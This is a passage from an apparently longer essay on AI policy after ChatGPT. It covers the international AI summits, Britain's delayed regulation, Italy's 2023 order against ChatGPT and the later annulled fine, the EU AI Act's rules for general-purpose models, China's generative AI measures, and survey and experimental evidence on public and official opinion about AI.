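France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. China signed the closing statement this time, but the United States and Britain did not. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that in Paris, AI industry leaders and their political allies replaced a debate about safety with one about speed and competition. It describes the addition of innovation to the official agenda at Seoul as an early sign of this change. There was an even earlier sign at Bletchley, where the signatories recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

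By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the theme had moved from safety and action to "impact". Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) describes a wide discussion of who stands to benefit from AI. The broader agenda partly answered the complaint that Bletchley had been too narrow, but it took the series further from controlling dangerous models. None of the four summits produced a treaty or an inspection system.

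In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, the body's fourth name in less than two years. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have wanted to match the language of the new American administration, some of whose supporters had come to dislike the phrase "AI safety". They write that the institute's basic objectives stayed the same. Their view is informed but friendly, since their own centre had organised a conference with the institute a few months earlier. The institute has still lasted longer than anything else from the summit that needed a budget and staff.

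### A law promised and postponed

Sunak did not follow the summit with legislation. In his London speech he asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and Donelan indicated during the summit that the coming year's legislative programme would not include an AI bill. Peter Kyle, the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who had warned people of a threat to their way of life and then declined to act quickly. In February 2024 the government said that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but it kept the white paper's policy in the meantime.

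Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first legislative programme but did not introduce a bill in that session. Kyle, now the minister responsible, said that he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state and that this called for "a sense of humility". Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing American investment may explain part of the delay. Britain is also a much smaller market than the European Union, so a company that disliked British rules could more easily leave.

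In January 2025 Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, said that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". He was introducing a plan with 50 recommendations, most of them about using AI to improve growth and public services. Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley, wrote the plan.

The government responded faster to a harm that people could see. Early in 2026 ministers publicly objected to intimate images shared without consent through Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the company's social media site then removed the function. The government later targeted chatbots over illegal content. These actions did not depend on forecasts of what later models might do, and neither did the Take It Down Act in the United States.

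In July 2026, as Andy Burnham prepared to become prime minister, the Open Rights Group was still asking for a general AI law, according to Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026). The campaign group cited the growing use of AI in benefits, policing and border control, which are close to the everyday risks the declaration listed first. As of October 2026, Britain has no law that regulates the development of frontier models. Its institute can test a model before release but has no legal power to stop the release.

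## Binding rules in Italy, the European Union and China

Italy used an existing law to stop ChatGPT seven months before the Bletchley summit. The country's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order did not mention banning the chatbot, but OpenAI could hardly answer Italians without processing what they typed, so it blocked access from Italy.

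The European Union and China also wrote binding rules for companies. Both had started regulating AI before ChatGPT appeared, which makes it harder to work out what the chatbot changed.

### The order of 30 March 2023

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI, traces the case to press reports about a software bug on 20 March 2023. Besides the titles of other people's chats, the bug could have shown users the names and email addresses of paying subscribers, with the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) says the Garante was also responding to months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT.

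The Garante then checked the service itself and made four findings:

- OpenAI gave no privacy notice to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts.
- OpenAI did not check anyone's age, although its own terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over.

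The third finding was that the chatbot's best-known fault, making things up, breached the law. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a program that invents a criminal record for a real person may break it even if the error was unintentional. The other findings would have applied to many websites. The officials had opened the same page as everyone else, but they were looking for a privacy notice and an age check rather than judging how well the chatbot wrote.

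The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the authority's four-member board confirmed it on 8 April. The newspaper Il Foglio (2023) called the decision the first of its kind and rather disruptive, and observed that the Garante had reminded the public that Europe already had a law regulating AI in its data protection rules. The Garante could move quickly, without waiting for a policy window, because it already had a law, an office to enforce it and a president who could act in a day.

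### Four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to ask for a meeting, and its managers met the board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend its order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The company had to explain publicly how it used people's data for training, and let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT. It had to let people correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their conversations. It needed either their consent or a "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. It also had to ask users their age.

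OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done all this, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens refuse to have their data used for training. The Italian order therefore changed the service for people in other countries too.

Some of the changes did less than the list suggests. The age check asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and asked those between 13 and 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed, but a child could enter a false date. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and that people could meanwhile send an email or fill in the form. It had admitted at launch that it did not know how to stop ChatGPT making things up, and it still had no solution by the regulator's deadline.

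The two remaining conditions caused more trouble. The Garante wanted an information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and required advance approval of the content. On 15 May OpenAI reported newspaper notices and an interview with Mira Murati. Three days later the Garante objected that nobody had consulted it, and in June it called the revised plans below expectations and refused to let the campaign use its logo. In September OpenAI chose Yoti, a British company, for stricter age checks. One of Yoti's methods estimates a person's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

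### The fine, and why a court annulled it

The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign about the use of personal data. Most of the breaches were ones the Garante had identified in March 2023, but it added OpenAI's failures to report that month's bug to the regulator and to run the earlier campaign properly.

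OpenAI challenged the decision. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full sum, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), on which country's authority had the right to punish OpenAI, and did not examine whether the company had broken the law.

Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante had started its case lawfully in January 2024 but should have transferred it to the Irish authority in February.

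The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over breaches that had ended by February 2024, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. Colla found no legal basis for the distinction. She relied mainly on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. Under that opinion, any pending case moves to the new lead authority. She also reasoned that settling jurisdiction should not require first deciding the merits of a case, including whether a breach has ended.

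*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If so, no authority could punish what the company did at the launch. The commentary also argues that the judge erased the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it. She did give reasons for rejecting the distinction, though she never decided which of OpenAI's breaches had ended. Her point about certainty is good, but it does not settle whether any authority can punish the earlier conduct. The commentary is probably right that the EU's Court of Justice should decide the question.

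The Garante's only further appeal is to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. The Garante had not decided whether to appeal when the judgment came out in March, before the reasons were available. Published reports up to October 2026 do not appear to mention an appeal.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement decision in Europe covering ChatGPT's launch period. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in the spring of 2023. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force that April, but the task force's May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. By March 2026 the other investigations had produced no penalty for the launch period.

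The article nevertheless credits the Garante with real results, because within weeks OpenAI changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also suggests that pressure from regulators helped persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe. The dates in the judgment partly contradict this, since OpenAI created its Irish company just before the Garante acted. The order may still have made an EU base more attractive, in which case the Garante contributed to the change that later led it to lose the case.

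OpenAI also told the court that it had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular. This matches what its staff had told journalists, but the claim was also useful to OpenAI, which disputed whether the GDPR had applied to it from the day of the launch.

The judgment left the Garante's power to limit a service in place, and the Garante used the same power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025 (Garante, 2026).

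### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and put strict conditions on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It already covered chatbots, whose makers would have to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious.

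The proposal had no rules for the model underneath a chatbot. A small company that used GPT-3 to build a program for ranking job applicants would have had to document the program's data and test its accuracy, although only OpenAI knew what had gone into the model. OpenAI would have had no comparable duty, because it had not built a hiring tool.

The Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate, noticed the problem in 2021. That November Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, proposed stating explicitly that a general-purpose system did not fall under the law merely because someone had put it on the market. France, which took over the chair in January 2022, instead proposed duties for general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. In September 2022 OpenAI argued in a white paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though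 people might use it for high-risk purposes.

ChatGPT did not influence the Council's position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the chatbot's release. The member states' ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November, and the ministers made no changes. The text already covered "general purpose AI systems" and included answering questions among its examples of their functions.

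The Council's rule was weak, however. Providers of general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had worked out how to adapt them, which could take up to 18 months after the Act came into force. A provider could also avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

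### Parliament's text and the December deal

The European Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT appeared. Its two lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In February 2023 they suggested treating AI that wrote complex text without human oversight as high-risk. They later dropped the idea, but probably no one would have proposed it a year earlier. In April they and ten other members published a letter in which they promised rules designed for foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, and called for an international summit on powerful AI. Rishi Sunak announced his summit two months later.

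Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position placed duties on every foundation model, whatever its later use. Developers would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and document their models and enter them in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to prevent illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training. Parliament's press release gave ChatGPT as its example of a system these rules would cover.

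Unlike in the Council's text, the duties applied to the model itself, and a provider could no longer avoid them by adding a line to the instructions. The case for ChatGPT's influence on the Act is strongest here. The copyright rule may also reflect that influence, although image generators had already upset artists before ChatGPT's launch.

In May, a week after testifying to the US Senate, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He withdrew the threat within two days. Parliament's rules covered the models OpenAI was already selling, unlike the licences he had proposed to the senators.

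Parliament and the Council then had to agree on one text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead. French and German companies were developing such models, and the three governments feared that strict rules would hold these companies back. Italy's government took this position in the same year that the country's independent privacy regulator had suspended ChatGPT. Excitement over ChatGPT had made some governments want a European competitor, as it had at first in Britain.

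The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept binding rules but divided the models into two groups, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe. Developers of any general-purpose model have some documentation and transparency duties, and developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further testing and security duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on factors such as their size and number of business users.

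Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice the computation set by the European threshold. The Act's stricter duties would therefore cover the strongest chatbot already in use, which none of the American measures did. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, probably fell below the threshold and would have been subject only to the basic duties.

### Did ChatGPT change Parliament's mind?

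EU member states had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT's launch, while negotiating the Council's text of the AI Act. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which ChatGPT's launch and rapid spread led policymakers to focus on general-purpose AI. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives that account, and says that earlier rules around the world had mostly dealt with deepfakes and the control of information.

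Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024, a period with roughly two years on each side of ChatGPT's launch. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, reports that the launch had little effect on the stories told in these documents. Parliament kept describing AI as something governments could control, through coordinated regulation, for the benefit of identifiable groups, and it cast those involved as heroes and beneficiaries.

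If ChatGPT had frightened Parliament, one might expect the study to find more villains and victims after 2022, or at least less confidence that regulation would work. It found neither, which counts against the idea that the chatbot changed how members of Parliament saw AI. This fits poorly with Cheung's finding that British policymakers came to see AI as a threat to humanity, though Cheung studied a government whose senior figures had met worried company executives in private.

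The study does not rule out that ChatGPT affected the law. A member of the European Parliament could have believed in both 2021 and 2023 that AI was promising and manageable and needed common European rules, and still have voted in June 2023 to extend those rules to foundation models. The duties on these models were a substantial change to the text, even though the narrative around them was old. Goldmann and Plümer's evidence also comes from formal documents, which may change more slowly than the opinions of the people who write them.

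The AI Act would probably have covered general-purpose models even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, because the Council had already added them to its text and Parliament would have had to respond. But Parliament would probably have spent less time on them and proposed weaker requirements. Parliament's rules applied to the model regardless of its use, and negotiators kept that principle in December over the objections of the EU's three largest economies. For the Act, ChatGPT's release fits Birkland's description of a focusing event that strengthens a policy already in progress.

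### Duties in force, and the power to enforce them

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
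- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The second duty addresses the problem of the hiring program by letting the small company demand information from the developer. Developers who freely publish a model and its weights are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In July 2025, independent experts finished a voluntary code of practice for the Commission that explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused but is still bound by the duties.

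Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, though models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, examine a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American or British official had comparable powers over a model in October 2026. The Commission's right to examine a model is the nearest thing to the Franck Report's inspectors in any law described so far. It applies to companies with models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but not to the military programmes of rival states.

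The rules on uses, the main purpose of the 2021 proposal, have fared worse. In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to change how parts of the Act apply, especially to industrial AI and to products that other laws already regulate. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) describes this as the first real political admission that the Act had created major problems for companies. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules on models, which the 2021 proposal did not contain, therefore took effect before those duties.

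### China's rules came before its chatbots

China also had rules for AI before ChatGPT. Christodorescu and colleagues call its government an often overlooked first mover, which adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. The deepfake rules applied more broadly to "deep synthesis", meaning the use of algorithms to produce or alter text, images, sound or video, and their examples included question-and-answer dialogue. Three Chinese agencies signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Under these rules, anyone offering a chatbot in China would have had to label its output.

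China's 2023 measures were the first legal framework named for generative AI, but much of their approach was already in the country's deep synthesis rules. Eiras and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the measures as the earliest legal framework aimed specifically at such systems.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the same day on which the Garante set its conditions for OpenAI. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. They had softened it considerably:

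| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers as well as providers, including for research | Only providers of services to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is truthful and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
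| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | None of their own; existing laws apply |

Nobody could have guaranteed that everything in the training data was true, because language models learn from enormous collections of text that cannot be checked line by line. Christodorescu and colleagues think the narrower scope mattered more, because it left hospitals, factories and government offices free to use generative AI internally without meeting these requirements. The final text also gained articles on promoting innovation. Christodorescu and colleagues interpret the changes as a compromise in which the Communist Party accepted some risk to its control of information to keep up with the United States.

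The final measures are still strict about systems available to the public. Content must uphold the party's core values and must not break its censorship rules. Providers assess their own systems against detailed security standards and are liable for what the systems produce. If a chatbot writes something illegal, its provider must inform the authorities and then suspend, retrain or otherwise change the system.

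### Whether the public had to use it

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and the state's internet filters blocked its website. Some people got access anyway by using foreign phone numbers and software that hides a user's location, or by buying accounts from resellers. Nobody knows how many did, but most people in China could not simply open the site and use it, as people in Washington or Rome could.

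The Chinese government still wrote binding rules, and it did so faster than the EU. It was also responding to domestic products. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, less than four weeks before the draft measures, and the e-commerce company Alibaba presented its own on the day the draft appeared. Both companies were trying to match ChatGPT, so its launch influenced the Chinese rules partly through competition between companies. Chinese officials could read about ChatGPT, and some could presumably try it, but they did not need to wait for the public's reaction.

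In China, the rules came before wide public use of chatbots. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the measures took effect, and several competitors opened theirs at about the same time. In the United States, ChatGPT had been available for eleven months when Biden signed his executive order on AI.

China's speed has other possible explanations. Its regulator answers to the party rather than to an elected parliament, and does not need to win a public debate before it acts. It had also spent years controlling what people could post online, so it needed little demonstration to see the danger in a program that could write fluent text on any subject without an editor. The Garante was similarly quick to find in ChatGPT the kind of harm described in the law it enforced, although the two authorities were protecting very different things.

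The Chinese case therefore makes it doubtful that millions of people must try a technology before a government will regulate it. It is weaker evidence about democracies, where legislators depend more on what voters have noticed. It also does not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of earlier policy. If no American company had shown how many people wanted to talk to a language model, the April draft might have come later or taken the form of an amendment to the deep synthesis rules. Chinese officials learned of this demand from foreign news and from the sudden activity of their own companies.

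## How officials and the public changed their minds between 2022 and 2023

Governments can write new rules without their members changing their minds, as the European Parliament may have done, so surveys are a more direct way to measure changes in opinion. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in the United States about AI in the spring of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's launch. They asked 504 officials the same questions in May and June 2023, about half a year after it.

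The officials served counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents, and about 57% were Republicans. Most did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, but local policy sometimes affects higher levels of government. For example, Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law.

### More support for regulation, but not for any particular rule

The share of the officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16. A change in the party mix cannot explain the overall rise, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered the total.

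Hatz and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for party, age, gender, education and the kind of place an official served. It scores each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The estimated rise is 0.374 points for Democrats, and for Republicans it is

0.374 + 2 × 0.142 = 0.658.

The 0.142 is the extra change for each step away from the Democrats, counting independents as one step away and Republicans as two. It was not statistically significant, so the evidence that support rose is much stronger than the evidence that Republicans moved further.

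Officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one.

Officials' support did not change significantly for any of the 15 specific policies in the survey. The most popular were stricter data privacy rules (80% support across both years), retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation (76%), and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). However, each official saw only five of the policies, so the sample for each policy was smaller and changes were harder to detect.

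The results on AI's specific effects depend on how one treats the officials who answered "I don't know". The main analysis counts them as neutral and finds no significant change in views on any effect, from jobs to surveillance. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated these officials' opinions from their other answers, officials in 2023 appeared significantly more pessimistic than those in 2022 about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Support for the specific policies stayed flat in both analyses.

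In 2023 more officials wanted the government to act on AI, but they had not settled on what it should do. More than half of the officials in the two surveys felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Congress was in much the same position after the May 2023 hearing.

### Why the two surveys cannot isolate ChatGPT

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is too large to be explained by chance alone, which would rarely produce a gap of more than six points with samples of about 500.

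The two samples contained different people, so the surveys cannot show whether any particular official changed their mind. The officials who answered in 2023 may also have differed from those who answered in 2022 in ways that the statistical adjustments miss. For instance, officials worried by news about AI might have been more willing to finish a survey about it.

Between the two surveys, companies also released GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and two popular image generators, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Sam Altman testified to the Senate at about the time of the second survey. No comparison group experienced these events without ChatGPT, so the surveys cannot isolate its effect. Two surveys also cannot show whether support was already rising before 2022. Hatz and colleagues report no question about whether officials had ever used a chatbot.

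The four researchers admit most of this. They write that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences" and warn that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers. They also note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, and they think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advances. Their forecast is a sensible guess, but it assumes that the releases caused the first jump, which their survey cannot establish.

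### The public's concern, and when it rose

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about AI more often, which helps show whether there was an earlier trend. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

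Pew conducted its 2022 survey from 12 to 18 December, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it does not quite measure opinion before the launch (Pew Research Center, 2026). The question was also worded differently in 2021, when it included a short description of AI. Even so, concern seems to have barely changed between November 2021 and December 2022. Neither the image generators of 2022 nor ChatGPT's first two weeks appears to have worried many more people.

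The whole rise in concern came in the next seven and a half months. Alec Tyson, who helped direct the research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that it was "a notable shift in public opinion". The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who were mostly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

Wider awareness of AI is unlikely to fully explain the rise in public concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* finds that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by only seven points, to 33%, and that they were less worried than those who had heard a little (47% against 58%). Concern also rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little, so what people heard about AI had probably changed more than the number of people hearing about it.

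### Most of the worried had not used it

Few Americans had tried ChatGPT by early 2023. In March, Pew found that 58% of adults had heard of it and 14% had used it, according to infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023). The other 42% had heard nothing about it, according to PRSA's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023). Pew has published no figure for December 2022, but the share of users then can hardly have been above 14%, since the question was whether people had ever used ChatGPT. Most Americans still had not used it when Pew surveyed them from 17 to 23 July, and Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* gives the 2023 share as 18%.

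The table sets this use beside the rise in concern, for each age group. All figures are percentages of American adults.

| Age | More concerned than excited, December 2022 | More concerned than excited, August 2023 | Had used ChatGPT, 2023 | More concerned than excited, June 2026 | Used ChatGPT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 33 | 55 | 61 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 21 | 51 | 55 |
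| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 13 | 47 | 37 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 4 | 59 | 19 |
| All adults | 38 | 52 | 18 | 52 | 44 |

Among people aged 65 and over, concern rose by 16 points, while only 4% had ever used ChatGPT. Even if all of those users became worried during these months, about 12 of the 16 points must have come from people who had never used it.

Among adults as a whole, 18% had used ChatGPT and concern rose by 14 points. Users could account for the whole rise only if nearly four in five of them had become mostly concerned. That is hard to believe, especially as adults under 30, who used ChatGPT most, shifted towards concern slightly less than the oldest adults did. Most of the people whose views changed had almost certainly not used it.

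After 2023, the share of U.S. adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, while overall concern about AI ended at the level where it started. This again does not fit the idea that use drives opinion in one direction. The 2026 question also asked about other chatbots, but the growth is too large for that difference to matter much. About half of adults now use some chatbot, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*.

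Overall concern stayed flat, but it moved in opposite directions by age. Among people aged 50 to 64, use nearly tripled and concern fell by 12 points. Among those under 30, use nearly doubled and concern rose by 13 points, so that a majority were mostly worried for the first time. Jobs may be part of the reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. These are group averages, so they cannot show whether the people who started using ChatGPT were the ones whose views changed.

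### Who was talking about AI, and about which risks

If most people had not used ChatGPT, they had to base their opinions on what others said about it. Tweets about it in the first two months were fairly favorable. Rauchfleisch and colleagues classified 51% of them as neutral and 31% as positive, which leaves about 18% negative. Among the users whose occupations they could identify, computer programmers wrote 14% of the tweets, managers 11% and graphic designers 9%.

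Complaints came in bursts. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors angrily objected on grounds of ethics and the value of creative work. People in countries with more individualistic cultures joined the discussion earlier and were more negative.

Twitter's tone soured mainly because sceptics joined the discussion later. That cannot explain Pew's results, because its surveys represent all American adults each time. Concern rose by 14 points in eight months, so many people must have changed their minds. The two findings are compatible because the Twitter data stop on 1 February 2023, before the Bing chatbot's declaration of love and the spring's open letters. The Twitter data also begin on the day of ChatGPT's launch and record approval or disapproval rather than particular risks, so they cannot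 show what people feared before the launch or whether those fears changed.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and company staff wrote the other four together. Politicians wrote fewer than a fifth of the pieces, although they have traditionally shaped Swedish opinion through strong parties.

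Three readers, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science, then sorted the pieces by whether risk was central to the argument and, if so, what kind. They classed concrete present problems as short-term risks, and hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence as long-term risks. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models. Much of the international press coverage that followed was about human extinction. Swedish writers on the whole worried about more immediate problems, even though a Swedish physicist, Max Tegmark, had started the letter.

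The evidence is thin, though. It comes from only 74 articles over more than two decades, and the readers divided these up without checking each other's judgements. Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary. ChatGPT was also available for only one month of 2022, so the change they date from that year may have begun without it.

A study by the researcher Nguyen looked at English-language news articles, mostly American, from before ChatGPT's launch. Of the articles centred on AI, 47% explicitly discussed risks, which Nguyen grouped into cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and biased data. Mentions of risk fell in 2020 and 2021, so the concern of 2023 does not seem to have continued a rising trend in the news.

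Most of the specific worries were already familiar. In August 2023, 53% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was doing more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, and only 10% said the reverse. They were much more positive about finding products online, with 49% saying AI mostly helped. In the two surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 83% of local officials expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Nguyen had found both worries in the news before ChatGPT's release.

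### Concern without first-hand use

The Franck Report's proposed demonstration of the atomic bomb relied on delegates seeing the explosion for themselves. In the United States, though, concern about AI rose most in a year when fewer than one in five adults had tried ChatGPT. It rose at least as much among older adults, few of whom had tried it, as among younger ones. When tens of millions more people tried ChatGPT, the national level of concern did not change.

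ChatGPT may have alarmed the public mainly indirectly, through news reports, warnings from scientists and conversations with people who had used it. Or using a chatbot may reassure some people and frighten others, so that the effects cancel out in a national average. Surveys like these cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would take experiments that give a chatbot to some people and not to others.

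## What using a chatbot does to a person's views on AI

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants use the chatbot, then ask everyone the same questions. Apart from chance variation, the two groups should be alike in every other way, so a large enough difference between their answers is a causal effect of use. Survey results are only correlational, because surveys compare people who chose to try ChatGPT with people who did not, and whatever led some of them to try it, such as youth, curiosity or a desk job, may also have shaped their views on AI.

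A few teams ran experiments between February and July 2023, when many people had still never talked to a chatbot. The people who used ChatGPT mostly came away less worried, which does not fit well with the view that using it frightened people into wanting regulation.

### Three work tasks in July 2023

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran the largest chatbot experiment of that year, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?*, with 1,041 working-age British adults recruited through the polling company YouGov. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, because the researchers could not build the chatbot into the survey. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 to do them without it.

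The participants first improved a rude and badly spelt email about a dispute at work. They then judged how persuasively two texts of about 500 words argued for and against a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Finally, they answered three questions about a difficult passage, adapted from a practice test for American law schools. The survey took about 28 minutes. YouGov paid participants double its normal rate, with a bonus for the best tenth of each group, to give them a reason to try.

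The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed with a statement about AI, or who thought they were likely to lose their job within five years.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me will probably benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 |
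| AI seriously threatens humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 |
| I will lose my job to someone better with technology | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 |

Chance could easily have produced the two differences about jobs, but probably not the other four. The margin of error is about six points, so the true effect on the belief that AI threatens humanity could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. A clear majority of the people who had just used ChatGPT still wanted the government to limit some forms of AI.

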